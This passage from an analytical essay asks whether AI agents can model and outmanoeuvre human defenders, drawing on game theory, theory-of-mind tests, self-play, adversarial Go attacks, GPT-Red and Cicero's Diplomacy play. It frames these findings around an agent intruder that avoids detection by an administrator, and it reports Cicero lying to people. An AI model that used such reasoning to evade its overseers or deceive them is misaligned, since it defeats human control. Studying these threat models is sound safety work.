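Such a team could make an attack's duration matter much more. The median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours, but with nobody watching, both models succeeded every time. If a security team had a 10% chance of noticing the intruder in each hour, the slower model would have about a 1% chance of finishing a median run unnoticed, and the faster one about 20%. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, at 5 hours 18 minutes, would go unnoticed 57% of the time. The 10% figure is invented, and nobody has published the real one for these models. An agent that recognised the danger might also work more quietly, which could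 take longer but make it less likely to be noticed in any given hour.

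## Must an agent model other minds to outmanoeuvre people?

An intruder that works quietly because someone may be watching already has a crude model of its opponent. The model includes a defender who reacts to noise, but not what she concludes from it or where she expects the intruder to go next. Whether the intruder also needs to represent those things depends on the contest and on how far ahead the defender thinks.

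### Orders of reasoning

The philosopher Daniel Dennett graded minds by orders of intentionality. An agent that believes a backup folder is open has a first-order belief. Its belief that the administrator believes the folder is locked is second-order, and its belief that she wants it to believe the folder is locked is third-order. Game theorists usually start counting with the opponent model, so "she will lock the folder" is one layer and "she thinks I will try the folder" is two. An *order of reasoning* in their sense is one lower than Dennett's.

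A guessing game shows how the orders differ. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Players of order 0 don't think about the others, so their guesses scatter and average about 50. A player of order 1 expects that and picks two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A player of order 2 expects everyone else to pick 33.3 and chooses 22.2, and a player of order 3 chooses 14.8. The guesses approach zero as the order rises. Zero is the game's equilibrium, because if everyone picks it, nobody can do better by changing.

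People rarely reason that far. In 2004 the economists Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed a "cognitive hierarchy" model, in which each player assumes that everyone else takes fewer steps of reasoning and responds to a mix of those players. An average of about 1.5 steps fitted data from many games. At that average, the model predicts that a bit over a fifth of players take no steps, a third take one, a quarter take two and the rest take more. Their guesses in the two-thirds game would average about 33.5, so the winning number would be about 22. A guess of 22.2 would be almost perfect, while 14.8 would be too low. A player who reasoned all the way to zero would miss by twice as much as one who took a single step.

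Reasoning too many steps ahead can also make an agent lose, so extra steps help only if it knows how many its opponent takes. Suppose an agent can look for the customer records in the backup folder or on a colleague's laptop, and the administrator has time to guard only one of them. An agent that doesn't think about her tries the backup, the obvious place. An administrator who reasons one step ahead expects this and guards the backup, so an agent that reasons two steps ahead tries the laptop. An administrator who reasons three steps ahead would guard the laptop, and an agent that reasons four steps ahead would return to the backup. Against the one-step administrator, the two-step agent gets the records, but the four-step agent finds the backup guarded.

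### The cost of nested beliefs

Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi formalised nested beliefs in 2005 as the interactive partially observable Markov decision process, or I-POMDP. An ordinary POMDP describes an agent that can't see the whole situation. The agent gives each possible state of the world a probability and revises these probabilities as it observes more. In an I-POMDP, the state also includes a model of the other party's beliefs and how it acts on them. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) describes the levels of nesting. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about its surroundings. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about which level-0 agent it is dealing with, and a level-2 agent has beliefs about level-1 agents, who have beliefs about it.

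The amount of computation grows quickly with each level, even in a small example. Suppose the only open question is whether the backup is locked, and everyone rounds probabilities to the nearest 10%. A level-0 administrator can then hold 11 different beliefs. A level-1 agent has to spread its probabilities over 22 combinations, since the folder has two possible states and the administrator has 11 possible beliefs. With the same rounding, there are about 44 million ways to do that. A level-2 administrator would have to consider all 44 million for each state of the folder, and work out how the agent's beliefs would change after every observation. Biswas and colleagues call exact solutions intractable, and people don't do this calculation when they outguess each other.

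### Winning without knowing the opponent

In 2019, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm reported that their program Pluribus had beaten professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Pluribus had trained by self-play, against copies of itself. Professional players study each other's habits, but Pluribus didn't model individual opponents or adjust to their weaknesses.

Pluribus is designed to play close to equilibrium. When it chooses a bet, it calculates what it would do with every hand it could be holding, because its opponents don't know which one it has. It can then mix its bets so that they reveal little about its hand. This accounts for what any observer could infer from a bet, without requiring a model of what a particular player believes or fears.

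In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an exact equilibrium strategy, like the even mix in matching pennies, cannot lose on average. This guarantee doesn't extend to games with three or more players, because each may be following a different equilibrium, or two may work together against the third. Pluribus's success against five opponents at once is therefore an experimental result, not a consequence of a theorem. The guarantee also fails for two players whose interests partly coincide. Two drivers approaching each other are safe if both keep left or both keep right, but a driver who keeps left because that is an equilibrium will crash into one who keeps right.

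Poker also has fixed rules and known payoffs, which let a program calculate an equilibrium. But an administrator can suspend the agent's account, ring a colleague or unplug the server, and the agent may not know how much disruption she would accept to stop it. Equilibrium play could still help with a part of the contest that has definite options, such as the choice of road in the convoy problem, but not with the rest.

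Agents can also influence an opponent without representing its beliefs. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) paired two copies of a small language model in repeated games, including matching pennies. One copy updated its strategy after every 20-round episode and treated the other as part of a fixed environment. The other, called the shaper, updated only after every five episodes, so its training reward reflected how its play affected what the first copy learned. Its prompt gave the last round's moves and a running count of earlier outcomes, and it did no written reasoning. The shaper learned to steer the first copy into patterns it could exploit, but it needed hundreds of training cycles and faced an opponent that did not account for being steered.

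Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue more generally that an agent can respond well to others without an explicit model of them. In reinforcement learning, methods with and without a model of the environment can produce the same behaviour, so we can't tell from an agent's success whether it models its opponent. But their argument covers only which behaviour is possible, not how many attempts an agent needs to learn it. That number matters against an alert administrator, who allows only a few attempts.

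### Tests of theory of mind

*Theory of mind* is psychologists' term for the ability to track what others believe, want and know. In a classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and then someone moves the marble to a box. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket seems to understand that Sally has a false belief. Language models often pass written versions of the test, but they may do so using only the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. Small changes to the stories have also made models fail.

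Street, Siy and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, tested theory of mind up to order 6 on Dennett's count. They wrote seven new stories of about 200 words each and asked people and language models whether statements about the characters' thoughts were true. Nearly 30,000 adults in Britain answered one question each. OpenAI's GPT-4 did about as well as people overall. At order 5, it got 82% right and people got 98%, a statistically significant difference. At order 6, it got 93% and people got 82%.

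Street and colleagues state in their abstract that GPT-4 exceeded adult performance at order 6, and *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) repeats the claim. But Street and colleagues' test found no significant difference at that order. Each order had only 14 statements, asked under four conditions, and people did much better at order 5 than at order 4 or 6, which suggests that the wording of particular statements mattered as much as depth. The human figures are also based on the majority answer to each statement, which is usually more accurate than a typical person's answer, so the comparison may understate how well GPT-4 did relative to a typical person.

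Results elsewhere are mixed. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 matched people on false-belief questions in one collection of tests but scored about ten percentage points below them on every task in another. Newer models probably do better, but a higher score would not show whether a model can use what it knows about someone's beliefs when it has to act.

### From knowing to acting

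To use a belief about what someone thinks, an agent has to predict what she will do as a result, and then choose its own move accordingly. Either step can fail. *SimpleToM* (2024) tests the first step with short stories in which one person lacks some information. Models were much better at saying what a character knew than at predicting or judging the character's behaviour. A similar mistake would be to say correctly that the administrator doesn't know about the copy on the laptop, and then predict that she will lock that copy.

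Riemer and colleagues tested the second step with rock-paper-scissors. The opponent chose one move and repeated it for 100 rounds. Players gained a point for each win and lost one for each loss, so a player choosing at random would average zero points per round, and a player who always gave the winning reply would average one. The researchers asked language models to predict the opponent's next move and, separately, to play.

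| Player | Predictions correct | Shortfall per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual shortfall per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The larger Llama model without chat training predicted the opponent almost perfectly but didn't use those predictions when choosing its moves. It again played the safe even mix, choosing each move about a third of the time, and missed nearly all the available points. The simple program in the last row was by far the best player, although it had nothing resembling a theory of mind and relied on a table of past moves and results.

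These models date from 2023, and later results with rock-paper-scissors are much better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the "knowing-doing gap" as a general failing of language models, citing an early version of Riemer and colleagues' work. The gap is a good reason to distrust question-and-answer tests as evidence about agents, but it is weaker evidence about what the newest agents can do.

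### Persuading someone whose mind is hidden

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) introduced MindGames, a persuasion game that requires both steps at once. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used a version in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal has three effects, and the target doesn't know four of these nine facts. The target initially prefers one of the two proposals the persuader doesn't want, and would prefer the other if it learned everything. It switches to the persuader's choice only if it learns two particular facts and not some of the others, so the persuader has to choose which facts to reveal.

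In the first experiment, the target was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and was unaffected by rhetoric. When the researchers showed persuaders the target's knowledge and preferences, OpenAI's o3 did very well. When persuaders had to find these out by asking, o3 did no better than chance. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions. o3 could have learned everything it needed by asking, so it failed to plan the conversation well, either in asking the right questions or in using the answers.

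Moore and colleagues then replaced the program with people, who first played the same role and later acted on their own opinions. With these targets, o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, though the difference was statistically significant only when o3 could see the target's knowledge and values. The researchers think o3 succeeded through rhetoric, helped by cooperative targets.

This is the best evidence in these experiments that an AI can get what it wants from people without working out what they are thinking. Fluent, plausible arguments work on many people, just as a common password opens many accounts. However, the people in the experiments weren't trying to stop o3 from doing anything. An administrator who has just withdrawn an agent's access has a reason to distrust its arguments, and she can refuse to discuss the matter.

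### Playing against bots

Repeated rock-paper-scissors tests whether a player can find and use a pattern in an opponent's moves. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, set six language models against two bots with simple rules and compared their results with those of people in an earlier experiment. The first bot repeated its move after a win and, after a loss, switched to the move that had just beaten it. People finished an average of 2 wins ahead of this bot and the models 4.5. The second bot repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move it had just beaten. People finished 6.4 wins ahead of this bot and the models 6.4 behind.

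Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models adjusted less than people to a change of opponent. The second bot is very easy to exploit, because a player who beats it once can keep winning by repeating the same move. People tend to repeat winning moves and change losing ones anyway, whereas against the first bot repeating a winning move leads only to a tie. Much of people's larger lead may therefore have come from this habit rather than from working out the rule.

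The models also varied widely around their average. DeepSeek-R1 finished 20 wins behind the second bot, about half of the six models' combined deficit, while Claude 3.7 finished slightly ahead. Every model's average is a multiple of one third, which suggests that each model played each bot only three times.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison with newer models. It used records of 411 people, who had each played one of 15 bots for up to 300 rounds, and had the models play 20 full games against every bot. Seven bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 beat these bots more often than people did, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. By the end of a game, people were winning at a similar rate. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller open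 model, got worse as games went on, perhaps because it couldn't make use of a long history. Neither the people nor the models did much better than chance against the most complicated rule.

The other eight bots adapted by looking for patterns in the player's moves and playing whatever would beat the next move they predicted. Everyone won less often against these bots. The two hardest beat people and GPT OSS 120B more often than they would have beaten a random player, while the three stronger models did only slightly better than random. These models avoided being exploited but didn't find a way to exploit the bots.

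To see why, Wang and colleagues searched automatically for short programs that predicted each player's choices. The best simple program for people tracked how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the Gemini models also used the opponent's previous move, and the one for GPT-5.1 used the previous two. All of these programs worked at order 1, meaning that they predicted the opponent from its record without allowing for the opponent predicting them. The adaptive bots also work at order 1, so a player at order 2, who works out what a bot expects, could beat it consistently. The programs only describe behaviour and needn't match what happens inside a model, but they fit the results well, since the models were better than people at order 1 and showed little sign of going further. All four researchers worked for Google, which makes two of the models.

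### Partners who adapt

Biswas and colleagues tested adaptation in a version of the cooperative video game Overcooked. Two cooks have to make the same dish without talking, and each can reach only some of the ingredients. The researchers connected OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to software that carried out steps such as chopping an ingredient, and gave the model a summary of earlier attempts with the same partner. It succeeded every time with partners who always made a particular dish, and in 89% of attempts with partners who could make every dish and adapted to it, though the difference could be due to chance.

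In the harder setting there were six dishes, and each adaptive partner could make only two of them. Success fell to 33%, which is how often a dish chosen at random would be one the partner could make. With non-adaptive partners in the same kitchen, it was still 100%. Adaptation alone can't explain the fall, because it had barely hurt the agent's performance in the easier setting. The adaptive partners had learned to wait until the other cook committed to a dish. Waiting works well when they can follow any choice, but it gives the other cook no clue about what they can make. GPT-6.1 Sol did learn something from its failures, as its success rate rose from 16% on the first attempt with a partner to 46% on the fifth.

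The researchers' own agent reached 77% in this setting. They built it in layers that copy the levels of an I-POMDP without the calculations. They first wrote simple cooks with fixed habits, then trained adaptive cooks against those, and then trained the agent against the adaptive cooks. It learned to pick up one ingredient and hold it to see what happened. Partners who could use the ingredient fetched the matching one after about 12 steps, compared with 29 for those who couldn't. When the agent had guessed wrong, it switched in 61% of attempts to something its partner could make, and about a fifth of those attempts succeeded. However, it had practised on 30 partners of the same general kind, while GPT-6.1 Sol had no special training.

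The results with bots and partners look contradictory mainly because the tasks required different things. The newer models did well when they could work out the answer from an opponent's or partner's past moves, as with the fixed-rule bots and the single-dish cooks. They did worse when the other party was predicting them, and when they had to act to uncover information, which o3 also struggled to do with the persuasion program. The age of the models matters too, and probably explains much of the gap between the two rock-paper-scissors experiments.

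An agent facing an administrator would often have both difficulties at once. A kitchen partner also benefits from responding honestly when someone holds up an ingredient, but an administrator has no reason to respond honestly when the agent tests her.

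## How do machines learn to beat opponents who adapt?

In the kitchen experiment, the agent that coped best with adaptive partners had trained with partners who adapt. Most machines that beat skilled people at games have similarly learned by playing against opponents that improve as they do.

The poker program Pluribus learned by *self-play*, in which a program starts with some way of choosing moves, even a random one, and plays thousands of games against a copy of itself. A learning rule then makes the moves that led to wins more likely and the moves that led to losses less likely. The improved program becomes the new opponent, and the process repeats. Because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, the games are neither hopeless nor too easy, and the program needs no teacher. Self-play has produced programs that beat the best people at chess and Go.

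A program that learns by playing against itself can also go in circles, which DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains using rock-paper-scissors. If the program favours rock, the next version learns to play paper. The one after that learns scissors but forgets how to beat rock, and the next goes back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, so the program seems to improve at each step, but after three rounds it is back where it began.

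One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which a program trains against a mixture of all its past versions. If those versions play rock, paper and scissors equally often, the program gains nothing by favouring any move. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture approaches an equilibrium, which in rock-paper-scissors is to play each move equally often.

### AlphaStar's league

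DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that this remedy wasn't enough for StarCraft II, a video game in which each player runs an economy and an army while seeing only part of the map. Some types of army form a cycle in which each beats the next, as in rock-paper-scissors. A program also soon beats most of its past versions almost every time, so it learns nothing from most of its games. DeepMind's solution was *league training*, which is self-play within a population that includes agents trained to find the others' weaknesses (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*).

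Twelve agents learned at the same time, and the league regularly saved frozen copies of them as opponents. Three were main agents, one for each of the game's three races, and they had to beat everyone. They played about a third of their games against each other's current versions and most of the rest against frozen copies, mainly those that still beat them. If an agent beats an opponent with probability x, the league weights that opponent by (1 − x) raised to some power. With a power of 2, three opponents that the agent beats 100%, 50% and 20% of the time would get 0%, 28% and 72% of these games.

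Three main exploiters played only against the three main agents, to find their weaknesses. When an exploiter could beat all three main agents more than 70% of the time, or reached its time limit, the league saved a copy of it and reset it to look for another weakness. Six league exploiters searched for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. An exploiter's strategy could be fragile, because it didn't have to work against other opponents. In a match described by Rock Paper Shotgun, AlphaStar used a single unit to plug a gap it had left in a defensive wall. Vinyals credited this habit especially to the exploiters.

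The researchers tested which opponents mattered by training simpler versions on one map with one race. The table compares four ways of choosing a main agent's opponents, all without exploiters.

| Opponents in training | Rating | Lowest win rate against its own past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | about 70% |
| Past versions that still win, more often | 1,273 | about 70% |
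| Half current version, half past versions that still win | 1,540 | about 70% |

Plain self-play comes within 21 rating points of the best method, so the rating alone doesn't show how much self-play forgets. Adding main exploiters to the best method raised its rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. By the researchers' formula, a player rated 1,824 beats one rated 1,540 in about three quarters of games. The same two additions raised a score for how well the whole population resists exploitation from 6% to 35% and then to 62%.

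Playing against opponents was not enough to train AlphaStar, which first learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded human games. Without any human data, its rating was only 149, below that of the game's own "very easy" opponent. The program is very unlikely to discover some better strategies through random experiments. Switching to an army of aircraft, for example, takes thousands of correct steps, and a clumsy first attempt does worse than the ground army the program has already learned to use.

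The finished program placed above 99.8% of ranked human players. It played only 30 games with each race at this stage and used anonymous accounts, so its opponents had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be if people played it repeatedly. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional who had lost to an earlier version, said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

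Some games don't need a league. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program that learned another strategy game by self-play, without human examples or a population of agents. It stayed at the top of the public rankings for two months and beat the strongest human players.

AlphaStar had also stopped learning by the time it played people. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a league-trained poker program that can adjust during play by reading a record of its opponent's earlier hands. It won more from weak opponents while staying competitive against equilibrium play, but only in two very small versions of poker, and the researchers had written the weak opponents by hand.

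### Hide-and-seek

Competing learners keep changing the task for each other, which can produce an *autocurriculum*, a sequence of ever harder problems. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI created one with a game of hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). The agents could move around, grab boxes and ramps, and lock them in place. At each moment, hiders gained a point if they were all out of sight and lost one otherwise, while seekers received the opposite score. Agents earned nothing for using objects. Seekers couldn't move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

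At first, the hiders only ran and the seekers only chased them. After about 25 million games, hiders were building shelters from boxes and locking them in place. About 75 million games later, seekers learned to push ramps up to the shelters and jump in. Within another 10 million games, hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building.

The researchers expected no further strategies, but after about 380 million games in total, seekers learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. The simulation allowed this because agents could push themselves along while holding the box beneath them. Hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building, though teams of one or two often ran out of time.

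Agents playing hide-and-seek learned to use physical objects in new ways because of pressure from their opponents. For comparison, the researchers trained other agents by rewarding them for reaching unfamiliar situations. These agents moved boxes a lot when the reward was based only on where the boxes were, but much less when it was based on everything an agent could observe. The hide-and-seek agents didn't need to be told which objects mattered, because competing against opponents gave them a reason to use those objects.

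The resulting skills carried over poorly to five tasks without opponents. On three of them, agents that had played hide-and-seek did slightly better than both agents trained to explore and agents starting from scratch. They did slightly worse than the explorers at counting hidden boxes. They also learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch, even though they had played hundreds of millions of games with shelters. Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to reuse easily.

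### Superhuman programs with a blind spot

Playing against copies of itself may not expose all of a program's weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training an adversary to beat a frozen copy of it. The adversary had access to the KataGo network's output for any position but not to its weights. Trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, the adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

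The adversary is poor at Go, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then capturing the ring. KataGo usually puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often corrects this estimate only one move before the capture. This is another rock-paper-scissors circle, since amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs.

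One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from records of the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program without a computer's help. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would be virtually certain to win. The adversary still won 72% of games even when KataGo searched ten million steps per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

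KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions that arise in the attack. The original adversary soon lost nearly every game, but after further training it won 47% of games against one of the improved versions. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions trained this way, along with two other defences. In one, an attacker and a defender trained in turn for nine rounds. The other used a different type of neural network, in case the design of KataGo's network had caused the blind spot. The last column gives results with 65,536 search steps per move.

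| Defence | Games lost to earlier adversaries | Games lost to an adversary trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on positions from known attacks | none to the original adversary | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few per cent | 42% |
| Different type of network | 2.5%, with less search | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a new adversary trained separately won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 steps per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Each new attack in those rounds also took much more computation than the defence against it, about 18 times as much overall. But attackers still needed only a fraction of the computation spent training the defended program from the beginning.

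Tseng and colleagues therefore distinguish a fixed attack, which is easy to stop, from an attacker who keeps searching. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring. A person who had learned to defend against one would have little trouble with the others, but the programs didn't generalise. A league might have found the weakness during training, though the researchers didn't try one. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* also suggests letting the defender keep learning while an attacker looks for weaknesses. The programs in these tests stayed fixed during each attack.

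A more recent comparison, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), found that programs trained with leagues and similar methods were mostly harder to exploit than one trained as a single player. But a newly trained exploiter eventually won more than half its games against each of them.

These results are a reason to be cautious about ordinary win records. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of its many users had exploited the weakness they found. Two months at the top of the Generals.io rankings is therefore weak evidence that the program there has no such weakness. Wiener's remark that a chess player is only as good as their worst moments applies to these programs, because an opponent who finds one weakness can exploit it in every game.

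Unlike someone facing a person, the attackers in Go could also practise against a frozen copy of their opponent as often as they liked without arousing suspicion. An agent can't practise on a frozen copy of an administrator, but a developer can make many copies of the agent and search them for weaknesses.

### Does practice with accidents prepare a program for opponents?

The single-player program in *Reinforcement Learning* suggests that practicing without opponents who learn leaves weaknesses for an opponent to find. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tests the loss of possible moves, which is closer to having tools break. In small games, including a simple form of poker, letting an adversary choose which of a player's moves to remove does far more damage than removing them at random, because the adversary can choose the moves that matter most.

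Training with random removals taught the player to cope with them, but gave it little protection against an attacker who chose the removals. An unprotected player averaged −2.45 under attack. Making moves unavailable at random during training improved this to −1.82, but another kind of random-removal training left it at −2.64.

This is direct evidence against the idea that experience with passive obstacles prepares an agent for opposition. But it comes from programs with nothing like a language model's general knowledge, so it doesn't show that a language model would fail to apply that experience to an opponent. Testing that would require training one group of language models only on broken tools and comparing it with a group without that training against a live defender.

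### Self-play for language models

There is better evidence that training against opponents helps language models solve problems that don't respond. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained small models by self-play on noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker, and a simple negotiation game, then tested them on eight sets of mathematics and other reasoning questions. The average score of one model with four billion parameters rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, without training on any of these questions. It had learned habits that are also useful in mathematics, such as working through cases one by one and weighing outcomes by their probabilities.

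It isn't clear how much of the improvement needed an opponent. The same model achieved more than half the gain, reaching 39.7%, by imitating 25,000 expert games. Liu and colleagues also mention earlier work in which training on single-player games improved models' mathematics. They did find that self-play kept producing harder games, whereas training against fixed opponents failed because models learned to exploit those opponents' habits. A model that had already learned to follow instructions gained only two percentage points, so some of the larger gains may reflect how little reasoning practice the other models had received.

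Language models can also take part in an arms race by writing programs that compete, without any change to the models. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used them to write programs for Core War, a game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. Each new program competed against all the previous winners, much as in fictitious self-play. Separate runs ended with programs that behaved similarly and did well against a wide range of opponents. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) points out that self-play of this kind looks for the most robust solution rather than every way to beat a particular opponent.

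In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), coding agents revised programs for attacking and defending simulated robots over eight generations. In the walking-robot experiment, the attackers began to target the new defence itself in the fifth and sixth generations. The researchers ran the contest only once for each of the two robots, so we don't know how often this would happen.

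Defence looked easier than attack in *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025). In a puzzle about guarding a password, language models wrote defences that stopped all 18 attackers within ten rounds. The attackers came from an earlier experiment and didn't adapt to the new defences, so this need not contradict the results in Go, where programs also defended well against attacks they had already seen.

Competition doesn't always make both sides better. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyses training in which one role sets programming tasks and another solves them. The setter does best when the solver succeeds at a certain low rate, and it can reach that rate with tasks that teach the solver nothing, such as guessing a hidden random number. Chess avoids this problem because its rules limit how a player can make the game difficult.

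### What do frontier models train against?

Much of the recent progress in language models' reasoning has come from reinforcement learning with fixed checkers, programs that test whether an answer is correct or code works. Liu and colleagues give OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples. The checker is a passive obstacle while a model trains, though developers may repair it after they notice a model cheating.

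OpenAI has also trained language models against opponents that learn. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to find inputs that make other models disobey their instructions. This attacker trained alongside a varied population of defenders and earned a reward when a defender failed. Defenders were rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. OpenAI reports that this training used as much computing power as some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs after initial training. It has used GPT-Red or its predecessors to generate practice attacks for every production model since GPT-5.2.

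In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-Red found more successful attacks than human testers, and its skill carried over to models and situations it hadn't trained on. Its skill seems more general than that of the Go adversary, which, without further training, won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other Go programs. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker that could revise its attempts after seeing the defender's responses succeeded more often than one making the same number of separate attempts.

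In these exercises, however, the attacker could try out several attacks before submitting one, and the defender didn't remember the trials. Failed trials therefore couldn't alert the defender, as in the retry model when the administrator notices nothing. The defenders learned between exercises, so the attacker did face adaptive opposition over the whole training run, but it didn't need to avoid being noticed while working out an attack.

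GPT-Red is a specialised attacker, separate from the models OpenAI releases. The released models practise resisting attacks, which may teach them something about how attackers think but gives them no direct practice at outmanoeuvring a watchful person. It isn't publicly known how much of frontier models' capability training uses live opponents, how this differs between developers, or whether any of those opponents remember earlier attempts and become harder to fool.

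## How do language models fare against people in negotiation, Diplomacy and hidden-role games?

A language model may do well against people without having trained against them, because much of the text it learned from shows people bargaining, arguing and lying. Contests with human players test this directly. How to interpret a win depends on whether the players knew they faced a machine, how long they had to learn its habits, and what they stood to lose.

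### How Cicero planned its conversations

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players command the European powers just before the First World War and compete for territory. Each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, then reveal their moves at the same time. Promises aren't binding. Players need each other's support to advance, but each wants to win alone, so alliances form and break.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Meta's program Cicero, which combined a planning module with a fairly small language model. The researchers couldn't rely on self-play alone, because it had already fallen short in a version of the game without talking. There, a program that was superhuman in two-player games did badly in games with several people because its moves didn't fit what human allies expected.

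Cicero's planner therefore began with a model that imitated human players and predicted each player's move from the board and the conversation so far. The planner then adjusted each prediction towards moves that would benefit that player. If everyone else's play is held fixed, the adjusted probability of a move is proportional to its probability under the imitation model multiplied by e^(v/λ), where v is the move's value to the player and a larger λ keeps the prediction closer to the imitation model's.

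Suppose that people who make a certain promise break it 20% of the time, and that breaking it would raise this player's expected score by 0.1. The planner estimates the chance of betrayal at 22% when λ = 1, 40% when λ = 0.1, and 97% when λ = 0.02. Cicero predicted what the sender would do from both the message and the sender's interests, without separately judging whether the message was a lie.

Cicero then chose its best move given these predictions and passed it to the language model, along with a desired move for its partner. The language model wrote a message consistent with both moves. Filters discarded messages that were nonsense, contradicted the plan or revealed too much. Cicero planned again whenever it sent or received a message.

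In one example, Cicero plays France and proposes a truce to England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will retreat and withdraws its own fleet. If England replies angrily, Cicero predicts an attack, so it attacks first with its fleet and leaves its armies at the coast to defend. If England agrees on condition that Cicero vacate two territories, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies at the coast, because moving them would leave it exposed. Cicero's predictions about other players therefore change with the conversation, and they also account for what each player hasn't been told. But they cover only the current turn, and Cicero doesn't account for how a message might affect a relationship later in the game.

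Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online Diplomacy league in 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Nobody told the players that a machine was in their game, and the negotiation periods lasted only five minutes. Opponents played about three games each on average and couldn't see usernames during play, so they had little chance to recognise Cicero from one game to the next.

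### Tactics or talk?

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this success came from talking. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. The players knew a machine was taking part. Before each negotiation they entered their planned moves, so the researchers could see whether the conversation changed those plans.

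A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, which Wongkamjan and colleagues describe as "nearly always". Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, though, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had had the same chance. It still had a clear advantage over people. It finished with an average of about 6.0 supply centres, the territories that count towards winning, compared with their 3.3, and it did better than they did with each of the seven countries.

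When people suggested a move that another person hadn't been planning, they succeeded 21.1% of the time, while Cicero succeeded with people only 10.9% of the time. The researchers conclude that Cicero won through tactics more than persuasion. The figures fit that conclusion, but the players knew about the machine and may have rejected reasonable suggestions from a player they took for a bot.

A second test removed some of Cicero's messages, but only in games between copies of Cicero. The best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, which could easily be chance, while playing France instead of a middling country added 2.8. Cicero therefore gained little from talking to copies of itself, but it may have gained more from talking to people, whom it persuaded somewhat more easily.

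Researchers also disagree about how honest Cicero was. Bakhtin and colleagues describe it as "largely honest and helpful", since it wrote messages to match the moves it intended at the time. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of examples, argues that Cicero broke agreements and made at least one commitment it had never intended to keep. After a ten-minute outage, it also gave a human player an excuse involving a girlfriend. Cicero's plans consisted only of moves, so its language model probably produced this lie by imitating human players, without calculation.

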